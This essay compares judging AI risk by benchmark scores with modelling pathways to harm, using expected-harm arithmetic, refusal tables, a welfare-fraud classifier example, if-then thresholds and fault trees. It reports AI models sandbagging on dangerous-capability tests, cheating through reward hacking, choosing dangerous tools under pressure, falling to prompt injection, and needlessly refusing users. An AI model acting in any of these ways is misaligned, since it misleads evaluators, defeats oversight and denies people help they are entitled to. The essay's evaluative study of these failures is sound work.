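# Benchmark scores and pathways to harm: two ways of assessing the risk of AI systems

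## What benchmarks measure and what a harm pathway describes

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. These assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute that draws on a meeting of more than 100 participants. Much of the evidence comes from standardised tests. A rival approach starts with the harm and works out the sequence of events that would have to happen for an AI system to cause it. People on both sides use the words "hazard", "risk" and "safety", but they don't always mean the same things by them.

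### The basic terms

A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The items might be exam questions, programming tasks or requests for help with a crime, and the score is usually the share that the system gets right or refuses. A static evaluation is a test whose items do not change in response to the system, its users or its attackers. Most safety benchmarks are static. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 186 used predefined, fixed data. In 143, each test consists of one prompt and one answer from the model.

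The vocabulary of risk comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier system is safe, uses the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk the same way. Harm is realised damage to people, property or institutions.

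The meaning of "hazard" is less settled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for an event or activity that could cause harm, which safety engineers would call a "hazardous event". Here, "hazard" always means the source of potential harm, such as a dangerous capability or a recurrent failure. Even with this definition, it can be hard to decide what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* takes the example of goal misspecification, where developers give a system an objective that only approximates what they want. It is unclear whether this is a hazard in any system or only in a superintelligent one that is scheming against the people in charge of it.

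A harm pathway, which many papers call a risk pathway, is the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. It generally treats model capabilities as the hazards, because the same capability can be used for good or bad ends. The steps between hazard and harm often involve people and organisations more than software. In one example from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), a laboratory synthesises a novel DNA sequence from AI-generated specifications without a safety review.

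A pathway can be described without numbers, but it becomes a risk model once someone attaches estimates of frequency, probability and damage to its steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into the same two parts, mapping the causal route from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is.

A high score on a test of virology knowledge indicates a hazard. A harm pathway would also describe who wants the knowledge, whether the model's safeguards stop them, whether they can obtain materials and do the laboratory work, whether anyone notices in time, and how many people fall ill if nobody does.

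### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

Tests of AI systems measure at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one as another.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By this definition, a model can have an ability without showing it on a test. The score alone can't distinguish a model that lacks the skill from one whose prompt or tools didn't bring it out.

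Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. In a sample item from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the model chooses between $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability, and $500 with 1% probability. The choice reflects the model's appetite for risk more than its arithmetic. The researchers built benchmarks for four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance.

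Asking a model about its tendencies is a weaker method than watching it act. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring a model's behaviour in deployment from its answers about a described scenario.

Safeguard tests measure what a system refuses and whether it still refuses under pressure. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, describes this work as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. It includes refusal testing, which it says evaluators can partly automate. Its best-practice document covers other evaluations but leaves safeguard testing out of scope.

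A single score often mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents and the scoring rule counts refusals as wrong answers, the model looks ignorant even if it knows the answers. Singapore AISI notes that some evaluators deal with this by testing "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the safeguards that make it refuse. Conversely, a refusal rate of 99% doesn't show what the model could do for someone who gets past the refusals. Regulators have adopted part of this distinction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities.

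### A formula for expected harm

One formula holds all of this together:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_x q(x) \cdot p(x) \cdot h(x)$$

Here x is a situation in which people use the system, q(x) is how often it occurs, p(x) is the chance of failure or misuse when it does, and h(x) is the average harm that follows. Deployment context (the users, tools, safeguards and procedures around the system) changes q. An adversary chooses q by steering towards situations where p is high. Institutions largely set h, because they decide what happens after the system produces its output.

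A benchmark of n items gives an estimate of something narrower, the average of p over those items:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

Each item carries the same weight 1/n, however rare or common it is in real use, and each failure counts the same, however much damage it would do. Situations that the designers left out carry no weight at all. Yu and colleagues found this pattern across most of the field. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 relied on a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The choice of situations was conservative too: 170 benchmarks tested for risks their designers had already defined, and two could turn up failures that nobody had anticipated. (The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the counts as indicative.)

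Yu and colleagues showed the effect of restoring q by multiplying the share of requests a model did not refuse in AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, by how common such requests were in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table gives their inputs for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and the result per million queries.

| Type of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
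|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

On the benchmark, violence and sexual content look about equally well guarded. In expected use they differ by a factor of almost ten, mostly because of q. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, WildChat is a biased sample and the exact figures deserve little trust, but a correction of this size would still be substantial even if the inputs were quite inaccurate. The table still lacks h, so its right-hand column is not enough reason to rank self-harm last.

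The same paper has a newer case in which p is identical and q is not. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios in which American teenagers bring up a suicide attempt, and scored the replies on a scale of counselling competence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below "good" equally often, 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because they put ChatGPT's share of the audience at 59% and Claude's at 3%. These estimates of exposure rest on assumed usage, and nobody has counted harmed teenagers. But a regulator who saw only the two failure rates would have no reason to look at one product before the other.

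Estimating h takes more guesswork. Yu and colleagues tried it for copyright, starting from the HarmBench benchmark, on which 0.6% of copyright-related attacks succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that about 1% of queries are attempts to get round the safeguards, that 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that a case costs about $31,600 in damages. The product is roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten. The litigation rate and the damages are part of h, and rights-holders and courts determine them. If half as many rights-holders sued, the expected liability would halve with no change to the model. The calculation covers the platform's legal bill and leaves out what the copyright holders lose. h is undefined until someone chooses whose losses to count, and a benchmark score doesn't determine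 that choice.

### A worked example: screening benefit claims

In a hypothetical example, a welfare agency uses a classifier to screen 1,000,000 benefit claims for fraud, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. On its test set, the classifier catches 90% of the fraud and clears 95% of the honest claims, for an overall accuracy of just under 95%. It performs exactly the same in use, so it correctly flags 9,000 fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 honest ones, which is 49,500 people. Only about 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

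How many of the 49,500 wrongly flagged claimants lose money depends on how the agency handles flags. If a flag stops payment automatically, all of them do. If a caseworker reviews each flag first and clears four in five of the honest claimants, 9,900 do. The classifier and its score are the same in both cases. In the formula, q for honest claims stays at 990,000 and p stays at 0.05, but the review cuts h from one lost payment per wrong flag to an average of one-fifth of a payment.

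The review requires caseworkers to read 58,500 files, and honest claimants wait while they do, so h is small but not zero for the people the caseworkers clear. A smaller q would have had the same effect on lost payments. An agency with 200,000 claims, the same share of fraud and no review would also wrongly stop 9,900 payments.

Suppose fraudsters can adapt, and the fraud in the test set came in two types, forged payslips (90% of cases, of which the classifier catches 95%) and invented dependants (10% of cases, of which it catches 45%), which together give the 90% on the test report. Once fraudsters learn that invented dependants get through more easily, they all switch. The classifier now catches 4,500 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and misses 5,500, where it used to miss 1,000. Its detection rate for each type is unchanged, but the fraudsters changed q, and the 90% was an average over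 the old mix of cases.

Whether the agency should use the classifier also depends on what it would do otherwise. If its staff, working without software, wrongly stopped payments to 60,000 honest people a year, even the version without a review would be an improvement for honest claimants. Bengio and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk, which is how much deploying a system adds to the risk already posed by existing models or other technologies.

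### Three positions on how to assess risk

People who judge by benchmarks compare systems on the same fixed tests, because others can repeat the tests and check the results. People who model pathways start from a harm, trace the steps that would lead to it, and try to estimate each step. People who study systems in use want evidence from field tests, audits and incident reports, because they think users and institutions strongly influence how a system affects people. The US standards agency, NIST, has moved some way towards studying use. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft NIST released for comment in August 2026, offers organisations a method for assessing the "real-world impact and outcomes" of AI systems.

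The positions overlap a good deal, and the dispute is over what a score can establish. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative risk models, and they list benchmark results, red-team exercises and observed incidents among the data that should update those models' estimates. Singapore AISI observes that developers and regulators often define their risk thresholds using key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as evaluation scores, that stand in for a value in a risk model. Yu and colleagues criticize safety benchmarks but want to repair and keep them.

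If two classifiers compete for the same job at the same agency, q and h in the formula are the same for both, so a classifier with a lower p in every type of situation will do less harm whatever the values of q and h. A score can support that comparison without any model of the pathway. The comparison is less reliable when one classifier is better only on average, since it may be worse on the claims where a stopped payment does the most damage. Whether either classifier is safe enough to switch on depends on the whole sum. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" here, meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

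## The case for judging risk by benchmark scores

A developer deciding whether to release a model next week has test scores but no evidence from use, because the model has no users yet. Anyone who thinks scores are poor evidence has to say what the developer should use instead, and most alternatives take longer, cost more or depend on guesses.

Running a fixed test takes computing time and a way to grade the answers. Testers can give every model the same items, so a buyer can compare products from different companies even if those companies agree about little else. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it and Anthropic had each run their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They could do this without sharing a theory of how AI causes harm.

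People who doubt a score can run the test again. Grading by an AI model adds some uncertainty, but evaluators can measure it. Yu and colleagues report that the AI judge and human graders for the AIR 2024 benchmark reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A dispute about how many people would try to make a chemical weapon with a chatbot's help is much harder to settle, because neither side has a test to rerun. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic researchers that has built performance benchmarks since 2018, expressed the hope behind this approach, which is that better measurement will help make AI systems safer, as well as faster and more accurate.

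A benchmark estimates p, the chance of failure in a given situation, but not q (how often the situation arises) or h (how much harm follows). There is very little data on q for rare, deliberate harms, so a number that leaves it out may be more useful than one that includes a bad guess, although critics treat the omission of q and h as the main defect of benchmarks. Tests of safeguards still depend partly on guesses about attackers, because someone has to choose which attacks to try.

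### The inability argument

In one case, a score could settle the matter without any knowledge of q or h. If p is zero in every situation that leads to some harm, the expected harm is zero however many people try to cause it. The inability argument is an attempt to show that a model is in this position:

1. To cause the harm with the model's help, someone needs the model to perform a certain task.
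2. The model cannot perform the task.
3. Therefore nobody can cause the harm with the model's help.

xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) has an example of the first step, in which a terrorist group that wants AI to help it synthesise chemical weapons needs a model with advanced scientific knowledge. For the second step, Yu and colleagues point to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which simply cannot produce the kind of weapon design that a model like GPT-5 might.

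The first step fails if there is another route to the same harm. A model that knows no chemistry might still write the emails that persuade a supplier to ship a restricted chemical. So the inability argument needs at least a rough harm pathway, because evaluators have to work out which tasks the harm requires before they can test for them.

The second step uses benchmark scores. Evaluators can't ask a model to take part in a real attack, so they test it on something easier, such as questions about laboratory technique. A model that fails these questions will almost certainly fail at the harder work, so a low score can rule out a danger, even though a model that passes may or may not manage that work.

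No test can show that a model's success rate is exactly zero. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the limit falls to about 0.3%. These limits apply only to tasks like the ones in the test and to people who use the model the way the testers did.

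That last condition is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that the test drew out the model's full ability. An attacker who has more patience than the testers, or who can train the model further, may get better performance from it, and the conclusion drawn from the score would then be false. To rely on the argument, a developer has to try at least as hard as any attacker will to get good performance from the model.

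Models could also temporarily underperform on dangerous-capability tests, either because a person told them to or of their own accord. Anthropic gives this warning in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. One response is to make a second inability argument, that the model can't undermine the test. Anthropic bases the third of three main claims in a safety document on the model's inability to undermine the company's assessment of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). The supporting evidence includes the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and the results of tests for sabotage. Like the first inability argument, this one gets weaker as models improve.

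Once a model passes a dangerous-capability test, the argument's second step is false and the argument no longer applies. The model may still be safe to release, but the developer needs another reason to think so, such as safeguards that block dangerous requests or evidence that the model won't act on its abilities. Tests exist for both, although the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misaligned behaviour as being at an early stage.

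PropensityBench, from Scale AI, a company that builds datasets and tests for AI developers, puts a model in a simulated high-stakes setting, gives it both dangerous and safe tools, and records which it chooses. The benchmark has 5,874 tasks. Scale AI reports that Qwen 3 8B, a small model, failed 57.8% of the time without pressure and 75.2% under the heaviest pressure. The much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 79% of the time under the heaviest pressure. These are 2025 models in simulated situations, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But a failure rate that rises by 17 points under pressure can't be used as p unless someone knows how often users will put the model under that kind of pressure. This means q matters again, and the score alone is no longer enough to judge the risk.

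### If-then thresholds

An if-then threshold turns the inability argument into a rule for future models. The developer commits in advance that if a model reaches a certain level on a dangerous-capability test, the developer will put specified safeguards in place before going further. The developer relies on the model's inability below the threshold and on the safeguards above it.

Models improve between tests, so the alarm threshold has to be below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer tests every three months, has never seen a score rise by more than 8 points between tests, and thinks determined outsiders could get a score 5 points higher than its own testers can. It should set the alarm at 60 − 8 − 5 = 47%. If a model scores 45%, the developer can continue working with it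 until the next test, because adding both allowances brings the score to only 58%. Samadi, in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, describes the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as procedures that include capability levels, early-warning tests, mitigations and deployment decisions.

Such a rule is attractive because people agree to it before they know which model will trigger it or how much money a delay would cost. Outsiders can check whether the developer followed the rule, as long as the developer publishes the test and the score.

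The 60% in the example is harder to defend. It has to come from a judgement about how much help a person with a given level of skill would need, and how much of that help a model with that score would provide. This judgement still relies on a harm pathway, which the developer may never write down. If the 60% figure is off by 20 points, testing the model more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

Developers can also change the rule. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will add safeguards, Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds and towards making a strong overall argument for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and objects that it makes trust in the company the central principle. An overall argument can include evidence that a fixed threshold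 leaves out, such as good reasons to suspect that the test is flawed. But it loses most of the appeal of scores, because an outsider can't check a judgement the way they can check whether a score is above a threshold.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup launched in December 2026, is a good example of what benchmarks can offer. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, covering catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical weapons, and more ordinary ones, such as bias and data protection. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It finds new attacks through public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes.

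Two press reports, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, highlighted results on reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The table combines these results with Gray Swan's own figures for some of the newest models. Lower figures are better throughout.

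| Benchmark | What the score counts | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse safeguards | Chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | The same, for biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
| Reward hacking | Share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
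| Prompt injection | Chance that an attacker compromises the model within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Differences this large are useful to a buyer, who could hardly have found them any other way. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, has in mind a company that wants to run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines and needs to know how it behaves by default. Like the agency choosing between two classifiers, that company can rely mostly on comparing p. It should still look at the test closest to its own use, and not choose by the developer's reputation alone. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, but the same company's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs on the reward-hacking test.

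The percentages in different rows don't mean the same thing. A 2.3% chance of a break within 15 attacks is a much better result than a 2.3% chance within one. Averages also don't show how failures are distributed. A model that scores 0.8% on reward hacking might cheat in about one run in 125 whatever the scenario, or in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario should expect a failure rate of 20%.

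According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models appear in the results, but there is no sign that this helped Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst reported result on prompt injection and was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026. A stronger reason for caution is that the test questions are private, which protects against contamination but also prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

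### The objection from measurement

Yu and colleagues doubt that most safety scores measure safety. They reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by how well people understand the risk being tested. They found that 170 test known risks with preset triggers, while 33 search for new examples of a known type of failure, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one causes the failure. Another five test for problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers mostly ignore, such as systems performing worse on data unlike their training data.

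A defender of benchmarks could reply that tests are supposed to cover known risks, and that looking for unknown ones is a different job. That seems fair, provided the builders tell users which risks they left out. They do so for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

The second complaint is that benchmark scores have no fixed scale, unlike thermometer readings, which are tied to physical events such as the freezing of water. Yu and colleagues point out that when a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because nobody has checked how the score relates to exposure. Only 79 of the benchmarks base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

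Yu and colleagues partly address this by correcting for how common each type of request is. They say the correction preserves the ranking of models, but that holds only within a single category, where every model's rate gets the same multiplier. The overall ranking can change, as two 2024 models in their data show. The figures below are unrefused requests per million queries, computed from their refusal rates and prevalences. (A table in their paper swaps Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates for violence and sexual content; the appendix has them the right way round.)

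| Type of request | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 Instruct (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 11 | 50 |
| Hate or toxicity | 126 | 249 |
| Violence or extremism | 1,360 | 1,640 |
| Sexual content | 18,500 | 11,700 |
| Total for the four types | about 20,000 | about 13,700 |

Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of requests on the whole benchmark and Llama 3 refused 70.9%, so Opus looks clearly safer. But when requests in these four categories are weighted by prevalence, Opus lets through almost 50% more than Llama 3 does, because it refused fewer requests for sexual content, by far the most common category of the four. Opus lets through about 6,800 more requests for sexual content and about 440 fewer in the other three categories, so it is still the safer model if a request in those three does more than about 15 times as much harm as a request for sexual content. That seems quite possible, but the benchmark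 score doesn't measure how severe the harms are.

Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. The margin is sensible, but the failure rate isn't always a lower bound. Many safety tests consist of attacks that experts wrote to be difficult, and a model may well fail on those more often than it does with ordinary users.

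### Repairing the tests

People who build benchmarks have mostly accepted these criticisms and started fixing the tests. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 popular benchmarks and compiled BenchRisk, a register of 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone making a real decision, with 196 precautions against them. They score each benchmark on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

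Each failure mode f starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity s between 0 and 1, and a benchmark earns points for the risk that its precautions remove:

$$\text{score} = \sum_f s_f \left(1 - \prod_m (1-a_m)(1-b_m)\right)$$

Here precaution m reduces the likelihood of the failure by a fraction a and its severity by a fraction b. One failure mode, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a test as often as they like. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, restricts testing on demand, and McGregor and colleagues judge that this cuts the likelihood of the failure by 70%. AILuminate gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points for this. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points.

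All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of the five qualities. BenchRisk's scores are expert judgements. When five of the co-authors separately scored one benchmark, they agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 precautions, a moderate level of agreement. BenchRisk also counts precautions taken, and doesn't measure how often people who relied on a benchmark made a bad decision. It provides a useful list of things to fix, and it calculates risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, the same method that risk modellers want to apply to AI systems.

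A model can get a perfect score on many safety tests by refusing everything, which is one of the most obvious faults to fix. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject and reports two scores, one for harmful answers and one for needless refusals. A model that refused everything would get the best score on the first and the worst on the second. But Scale AI ranks models by the first score and puts the second in parentheses, so that model would still top the table.

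Over-refusal was one of the main themes of a paper on safety evaluations that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026. Anthropic wrote that for a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (reported in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Claude 3 Haiku had a refusal rate of 97.8% for self-harm on AIR 2024. That rate is good news only if the test items ask for methods of self-harm, because refusal is a poor response to someone asking for help.

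The paper also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard describes an example in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and the conversation gradually turns out to be preparation for a romance scam. Each question looks harmless by itself. In Anthropic's method, one AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic recommends using new and varied questions to stop models from passing by recognising them. It also wants developers to check AI judges against human experts, because a judge may pass a harmful answer that comes with a warning.

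These changes make the tests more realistic but weaken some of the advantages of benchmarks. A simulated user says something different each time, so two runs are no longer the same test. The length of the conversation also affects the score. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad answer at each turn would fail 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. New items make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, and the human experts cost money. Developers can reduce these problems by fixing the number of turns, repeating each conversation many times and running old models on the new items, but this makes testing slower and more expensive.

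According to Ryan, Anthropic's most far-reaching recommendation is that safety tests should measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely. To grade the romance-scam conversation this way, an expert has to know how such scams work, which part the scammer finds difficult, and whether the model's answer made that part easier.

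## The case for tracing and estimating pathways to harm

Risk modellers want people to work out, before anyone runs a test, which steps of a scam or an attack are difficult and how much an AI system changes each one. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has led one of the most detailed attempts to do this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

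### Capability as a source of risk

Murray and colleagues object to if-then thresholds because a capability is only a source of risk, and measuring it doesn't measure the risk itself. Without an estimate of the expected damage before the safeguards go in, nobody can say how much of it the safeguards remove. A company could add filters, account checks and monitoring, and show that all of them work, without knowing whether it had cut the expected damage by 5% or 95%.

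A threshold on one capability can also miss risks from combinations of capabilities. A model that writes persuasive emails might be tolerable, and so might a model that finds weaknesses in software. But an attack that needs both skills becomes easier when one model has both, even if neither score reaches its threshold.

Many thresholds are also vague. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's account of its own work, cites an OpenAI threshold that a model crosses if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Meaningful" could describe a small improvement in a novice's chances or a very large one, and a company can reinterpret the word when the threshold becomes inconvenient. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the same problem of whether safeguards should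 become mandatory when AI increases cybercrime by 10% or at some other point. The answer depends on how much damage cybercrime already does. If it does $500 billion of damage a year, a 10% increase adds $50 billion.

Other industries set limits on the harm itself. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Murray and colleagues want AI developers to be able to make similar claims, for instance that they are 90% confident the expected damage from a model will exceed $1 billion a year if it scores above a certain level. A regulator could compare that estimate with a limit on damage.

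Part of the industry has accepted the case for tracing pathways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios and find the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. Murray and colleagues think this is worthwhile even without numbers, but they also want numerical forecasts because these are much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" rise in damage. If a model predicts a tenfold rise and the yearly figures don't change, someone has to find the mistake.

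### Fault trees and event trees

Risk modellers borrow two kinds of diagram from safety engineering. A fault tree works backward from the harm to the combinations of events that could cause it, while an event tree works forward from something going wrong to the possible outcomes.

The welfare agency from the earlier example illustrates both. Its classifier wrongly flags 5% of 990,000 honest claims, and caseworkers reviewing flagged claims fail to clear one honest claimant in five. Suppose the agency also loses the documents of one claimant in ten, and then stops the payment whatever the caseworker decides. The harm at the top of the fault tree is that an honest claimant's payment stops. This requires a wrong flag AND a failed review, and the review fails if the caseworker gets it wrong OR the documents go missing.

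At an AND gate, the probabilities multiply. At an OR gate with independent causes, the easiest method is to calculate the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

$$P(\text{review fails}) = 1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.1) = 0.28$$

$$P(\text{payment stops}) = 0.05 \times 0.28 = 0.014$$

The agency should therefore expect to stop payments to about 13,860 honest claimants. The agency can also use the tree to see where to intervene. If it lost no documents, the number would fall to about 9,900, with no change to the classifier or its score.

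An event tree for the same agency starts from the 49,500 wrong flags. The review clears 72% of these claimants, or 35,640 people, who only have to wait. If half of the others appeal successfully, 6,930 people get their money late and 6,930 never get it. The fault tree is better for finding all the ways to reach one bad outcome, while the event tree is more useful when a single failure can lead to outcomes of very different severity.

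Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and the aerospace industry adopted them. Nuclear regulators came to these methods later. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, they used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but sufficiently unlikely, so they had to estimate how likely such accidents were.

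The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of this kind, WASH-1400, in 1975. When the work began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The report drew heavy criticism, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But WASH-1400 had found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed through such events. Regulators kept the method and later set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

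SaferAI takes this history as a reason to publish imperfect estimates and let critics improve them. The analogy is weaker for cyberattacks because attackers and defenders adapt to each other, whereas publishing a reactor valve's failure rate doesn't change how the valve behaves. An estimate of cyberattack risk can therefore become outdated even if it was right at first.

### A three-step attack

The arithmetic of a basic risk model is short. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack 5 times a year. The attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, each assuming that the previous steps worked. A successful attack causes $2 million of damage.

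$$100 \times 5 \times (0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1) \times \$2\text{ million} = \$45\text{ million a year}$$

In the formula for expected harm, q is the 500 attempts, p is the product of the three probabilities, and h is the $2 million. The table shows the effect on expected harm if an AI system changes one or more of these inputs.

| Change | Successful attacks a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|
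| No AI | 22.5 | $45 million |
| First step rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 25 | $50 million |
| Second step rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 27 | $54 million |
| Third step rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 45 | $90 million |
| First and third steps both rise by 0.1 | 50 | $100 million |
| Attempts per group rise from 5 to 10 | 45 | $90 million |

Raising the first step's probability by 0.1 adds $5 million to the total, and raising the third's by the same amount adds $45 million. Raising a step's probability from p to p + d multiplies the total by 1 + d/p, so the same increase adds more when the step is less likely to succeed. If one test measures a skill for the first step and another measures a skill for the third, two models could improve by the same amount, one on each test, and have very different effects on risk. An average of the two test scores would not show this difference.

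In the last row, the groups gain no skill. If AI saves them enough time to attack twice as often, the damage doubles, but a test of attack skill wouldn't detect any change.

Analysts can also use the model to estimate how much damage a safeguard would prevent. Suppose an AI system raises the chances of success at the first and third steps, which increases the expected damage from $45 million to $100 million. A filter that blocks help with the first step reduces it to $90 million, while one that blocks help with the third reduces it to $50 million. If a different safeguard keeps four-fifths of the groups from using the AI system at all, the expected damage is 0.8 × $45 million + 0.2 × $100 million = $56 million. This safeguard removes $44 million of the $55 million that the AI system added.

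### Choosing scenarios and setting a baseline

The first of the six steps in Murray and colleagues' method is to choose which scenarios to model. They describe a cyberattack by its attacker, its target and its general type. They grade attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists at level 1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at level 5. Combining the categories gives 560 possibilities. They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favoured attacks that had often happened before and that AI seemed likely to help. They chose nine scenarios with advice from four cybersecurity experts.

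The second step is to break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues treat the probability of success in the most detail, dividing it up using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They include a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack.

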